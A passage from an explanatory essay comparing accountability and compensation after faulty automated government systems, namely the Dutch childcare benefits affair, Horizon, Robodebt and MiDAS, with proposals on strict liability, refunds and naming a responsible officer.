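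Besides using the model, the authority investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, assuming that most were involved in fraud. A more accurate model would have spared some families, but a rule that reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing amount would have limited the harm for every family.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report the same year. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists obtained documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the courts.

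Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021, two months before an election was due. Rutte's party won the election, and he led the next government. Prosecutors had already decided not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. The resignation was the most severe penalty the Dutch constitution offers, but it did the prime minister little harm and did not identify who had ignored the warnings.

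### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a mixture of programming, design and management failures. She described three other barriers to accountability besides the number of people involved: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

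MiDAS shows how responsibility can be spread across several parties. The vendors built the software to the agency's requirements, the agency let it decide some cases alone, investigators received cases it had already marked as suspicious, and the legislature set the penalty. Each could truthfully say that another party had played an essential part.

Investigations into Robodebt suggest that deliberate deception, as well as accident, can obscure who is responsible. According to SBS, the Australian broadcaster, an official report found that no one person was wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures. But NACC (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman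 in 2017. If officials withhold facts from their superiors and from outside investigators, a minister can say that nobody told him, and an ombudsman's findings can be incomplete.

Military targeting raises the same problem. A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war that began on February 28, 2026. On the war's first day, Palantir's Maven software helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that US officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that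 he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell what the person who made the final decision saw or how long that person had to check it.

### Four failures compared

| | Time until the authority admitted the error | Money paid, and by whom | Individuals sanctioned | Supplier's share |
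|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About 20 years (1999 to 2019) | £1,731 million by September 2026, from UK taxpayers | No charges by November 2026; a former chief executive lost an honour | Nothing by mid-2026 |
| Robodebt | About 4 years (2015 to 2019) | Refunds, then settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million, from Australian taxpayers | Four serving officials; two people found corrupt but not prosecuted | None; the government devised the method itself |
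| MiDAS | About 3 years (2013 to 2016) | About $21 million in refunds by 2017 and a $20 million settlement, from Michigan | The agency's director moved to another post; a court held supervisors immune | None of the $20 million |
| Dutch affair | About 6 years (2013 to 2019) | At least €30,000 for each parent recognised as a victim, from Dutch taxpayers | No prosecutions; the government resigned | None; the tax authority ran its own model |

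The dates of admission are approximate because authorities often change a practice before they admit it was wrong, as Michigan did. In all four cases, taxpayers paid almost all of the cost.

The British state has paid the most per person, with Horizon payments averaging about £124,000 across more than 14,000 people. Figures in *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) show that about 62 percent of the money had gone through the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, which is mainly for sub-postmasters who covered false shortfalls but were never convicted. LBC's *MPs criticise Fujitsu for not contributing ‘a penny’ to Post Office redress* puts the total cost of redress near £2 billion, including legal and administrative costs.

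Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute. He also admitted that Fujitsu had known about bugs and had helped the Post Office prosecute sub-postmasters, as Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu to cut UK jobs as Post Office scandal fallout hits sales* reported. At a later hearing, the committee's chair pointed out that Fujitsu had made no provision in its accounts for a payment, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Devlin's *Fujitsu refuses to say how much money it will pay* reported that Patterson said the company would decide on a figure once it had seen the public inquiry's report. In June 2026 the committee called for an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The inquiry had still not published its final report at the end of November.

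Fujitsu earned £453 million from British government contracts in the year to April 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*. The company had promised not to bid for new government work, but the promise did not cover existing customers.

The Post Office would probably not recover much by suing Fujitsu. Tax Policy Associates consulted commercial litigators for *Do Post Office failures stop it from suing Fujitsu?* (2024), which concluded that the Post Office's own failures were the main obstacle. Fujitsu's bugs created false shortfalls, but the Post Office chose to pursue people over them and to withhold evidence. Fujitsu can argue that much of the loss followed from those choices. This is a legal version of the many-hands problem, and it leaves taxpayers dependent on what Fujitsu is willing to contribute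 and what the government can negotiate.

Michigan's courts had to decide whether claimants could sue the state for damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could seek money for violations of their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch or the legislature had provided an adequate remedy. The agency had argued that its refunds and appeals were adequate. The ruling led to the $20 million settlement, which a judge gave final approval in 2024 for a class of roughly 3,000 people. That averages less than $7,000 per person before lawyers' fees, for events that began in 2013. Most of the people whom MiDAS accused were not in the class.

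Robodebt's victims won a second settlement because the first, in 2021, came before the royal commission uncovered what officials had known. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the first provided $112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money taken. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of $3,800 each, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

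### Why so few individuals faced consequences

The Australian Public Service Commission ran 16 inquiries into officials connected with Robodebt and published a summary with names removed in *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). It found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct 97 times, according to the Australian Council of Social Service. Four who still worked for the government received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands. Two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not punish them because they had left.

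The corruption inquiry examined six people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and cleared him and three others. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer the other two, Withnell and Wilson, to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court could not hear key admissions that the inquiry had obtained. Powers that help an inquiry find out what happened can therefore make a conviction harder. Centrelink had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account, and she called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

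*NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, published by Independent Australia, criticises the National Anti-Corruption Commission for hearing witnesses in private, partly to avoid prejudicing a future trial. New South Wales' anti-corruption body has held public hearings about politicians whom courts later convicted, so the risk of prejudice does not always justify private hearings.

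British police may yet bring charges over Horizon. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police have interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution. Earlier in 2026 the officer in charge said he would need 210 investigators to have the files ready by late 2027 or early 2028, but he has 135. Any trial would start more than 25 years after the first Horizon prosecutions. The most visible personal consequence so far is that Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lost her CBE, a state honour, in 2024.

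### Paying without proof of fault

Someone who sues over a faulty system may have to show that an official was careless, which is difficult when responsibility is divided. Under strict liability, the authority pays for the harm its system wrongly causes, however careful it was. French administrative courts have long accepted a limited version of this rule. In the *Cames* case of 1895, the Conseil d'État ordered the state to compensate an arsenal worker injured by a flying piece of metal, although nobody was at fault. Later decisions added that a few people should not bear an abnormal share of the burden of something the state does for everyone. This principle suits fraud detectors, which save money for all taxpayers but harm the honest people they accuse.

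Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault, but she still has to show that the decision was wrong and that it caused her loss. Strict liability also affects the authority's behaviour only if enough victims are compensated. In the earlier fraud example, an authority that compensated everyone it wrongly accused would accuse people only when fraud was at least 80 percent likely. If only one victim in twenty received the $8,000, a wrong accusation would cost the authority $500 on average, including staff time, and its threshold would fall to 20 percent. It would then act on the software's flags, which were right 27 percent of the time.

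Compensation also has to come from a budget that the responsible managers care about. The Post Office spent £100 million of taxpayers' money fighting the group action, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*, and settled it for £57.75 million. Taking compensation out of a benefits agency's budget could make the next claimants wait longer for an answer. A central fund could avoid this by charging each agency according to its record, as American unemployment insurance charges employers more if they lay off many workers.

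Strict liability should cover any wrongful accusation or wrongly stopped payment, whether a person or a system made the mistake, so that agencies do not gain by keeping bad manual procedures.

Suppliers face stricter rules in Europe, but these will not help most benefit claimants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect is too hard for the injured person to prove because the case is technically complex, a court can presume one. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a stopped benefit. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in other claims over AI. An authority can still set the supplier's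 share of any refunds and compensation in the contract. It has more bargaining power while negotiating that contract than the British government now has with Fujitsu.

### Refunds and compensation funds

People should not have to apply for a refund, because the authority knows whom it charged and how much they paid. In 2020 Australia began refunding money it had collected through income averaging, and people did not have to prove that their debts were wrong. The 2026 settlement, however, pays only people who registered. About 450,000 people are thought to have been affected, but only 125,000, just over a quarter, registered, though some of the others may not have qualified.

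Automatic remedies can miss people. Glenys Eaton and her husband were both prosecuted for the same offence in a Horizon case. Parliament's 2024 Act was supposed to quash such convictions, but Devlin reports that only his was overturned at first. The couple paid a barrister £5,000 and went to court before officials agreed that hers should be quashed too. An automatic scheme needs a quick way for people to challenge their exclusion.

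A refund does not cover harm suffered while the money was missing, such as eviction, bankruptcy or illness. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, who took part in the Robodebt litigation, had lost their sons to suicide after the young men received debt notices. Compensation funds are meant to cover some of these wider losses without a trial for each person. Individual assessments are more exact than fixed payments, which may be too low, but they are slower and more expensive.

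Britain has tried both fixed payments and redress based on court awards for Horizon. Many claimants on the Shortfall Scheme could take a fixed £75,000. The inquiry recommended that redress match what a civil court would award, and the government accepted this in the Department for Business and Trade's *Response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*. Some people who took the fixed sum now believe it was too little. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, they could ask for an independent review from November 2026.

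By June 2026 the legal costs of running the schemes had reached £126.1 million, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Legal costs equalled 9 percent of the redress paid under the Shortfall Scheme and 26 percent under the scheme for overturned convictions, where claims were generally larger and more complicated. These figures exclude the cost of claimants' own lawyers. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

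Compensation funds can also put the burden of proof back on the people who were wronged. Some sub-postmasters were told, often after many years, that they had too little evidence of a shortfall to qualify for a fixed sum. The government has since set up an independent review for them. A better default would be to accept a credible account of the loss unless the authority's records contradict it. This would let in some false claims, but keeping the records was the authority's responsibility.

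The Dutch scheme promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, even if the parent's losses were smaller. Some families therefore received more than they had lost, while those with larger losses still faced long individual assessments. Quick minimum payments with assessments afterwards seem the best compromise, provided that accepting the minimum does not end the claim. Payments should also not reduce the benefits that victims still receive. Australia is changing its laws to ensure this for the new Robodebt settlement, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

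Britain is also considering a permanent independent body to manage redress in future scandals, according to *Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*. Such a body would prevent the organisation that caused the harm from valuing the claims against it, and would save officials from having to design a new scheme while victims wait.

### Naming an officer in advance

A named officer would have to approve a system before use and answer for it afterwards. The officer should be senior enough to stop the system, since otherwise the authority could shift blame to her as it might to a caseworker. Her approval should record the test results she relied on, the known faults and the complaints received. A rule could also let the state fine her, even after she leaves, for her conduct in the post. Australia could not do this with its former department heads.

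Since 2016, British banks have had to give named senior managers written responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The original plan put the burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped this shortly before the rules took effect, after objections that it was unfair. The regulator therefore has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

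An authority can owe compensation without proof of fault while the state still has to prove fault before it punishes an official. That protection matters because a fine or a ban can end a career, and a manager who must prove her own innocence may refuse to approve useful software. A signed record of the approval makes fault easier to prove. If an officer approved a system without test results, the regulator can show this from the file, without having to establish what she privately knew.
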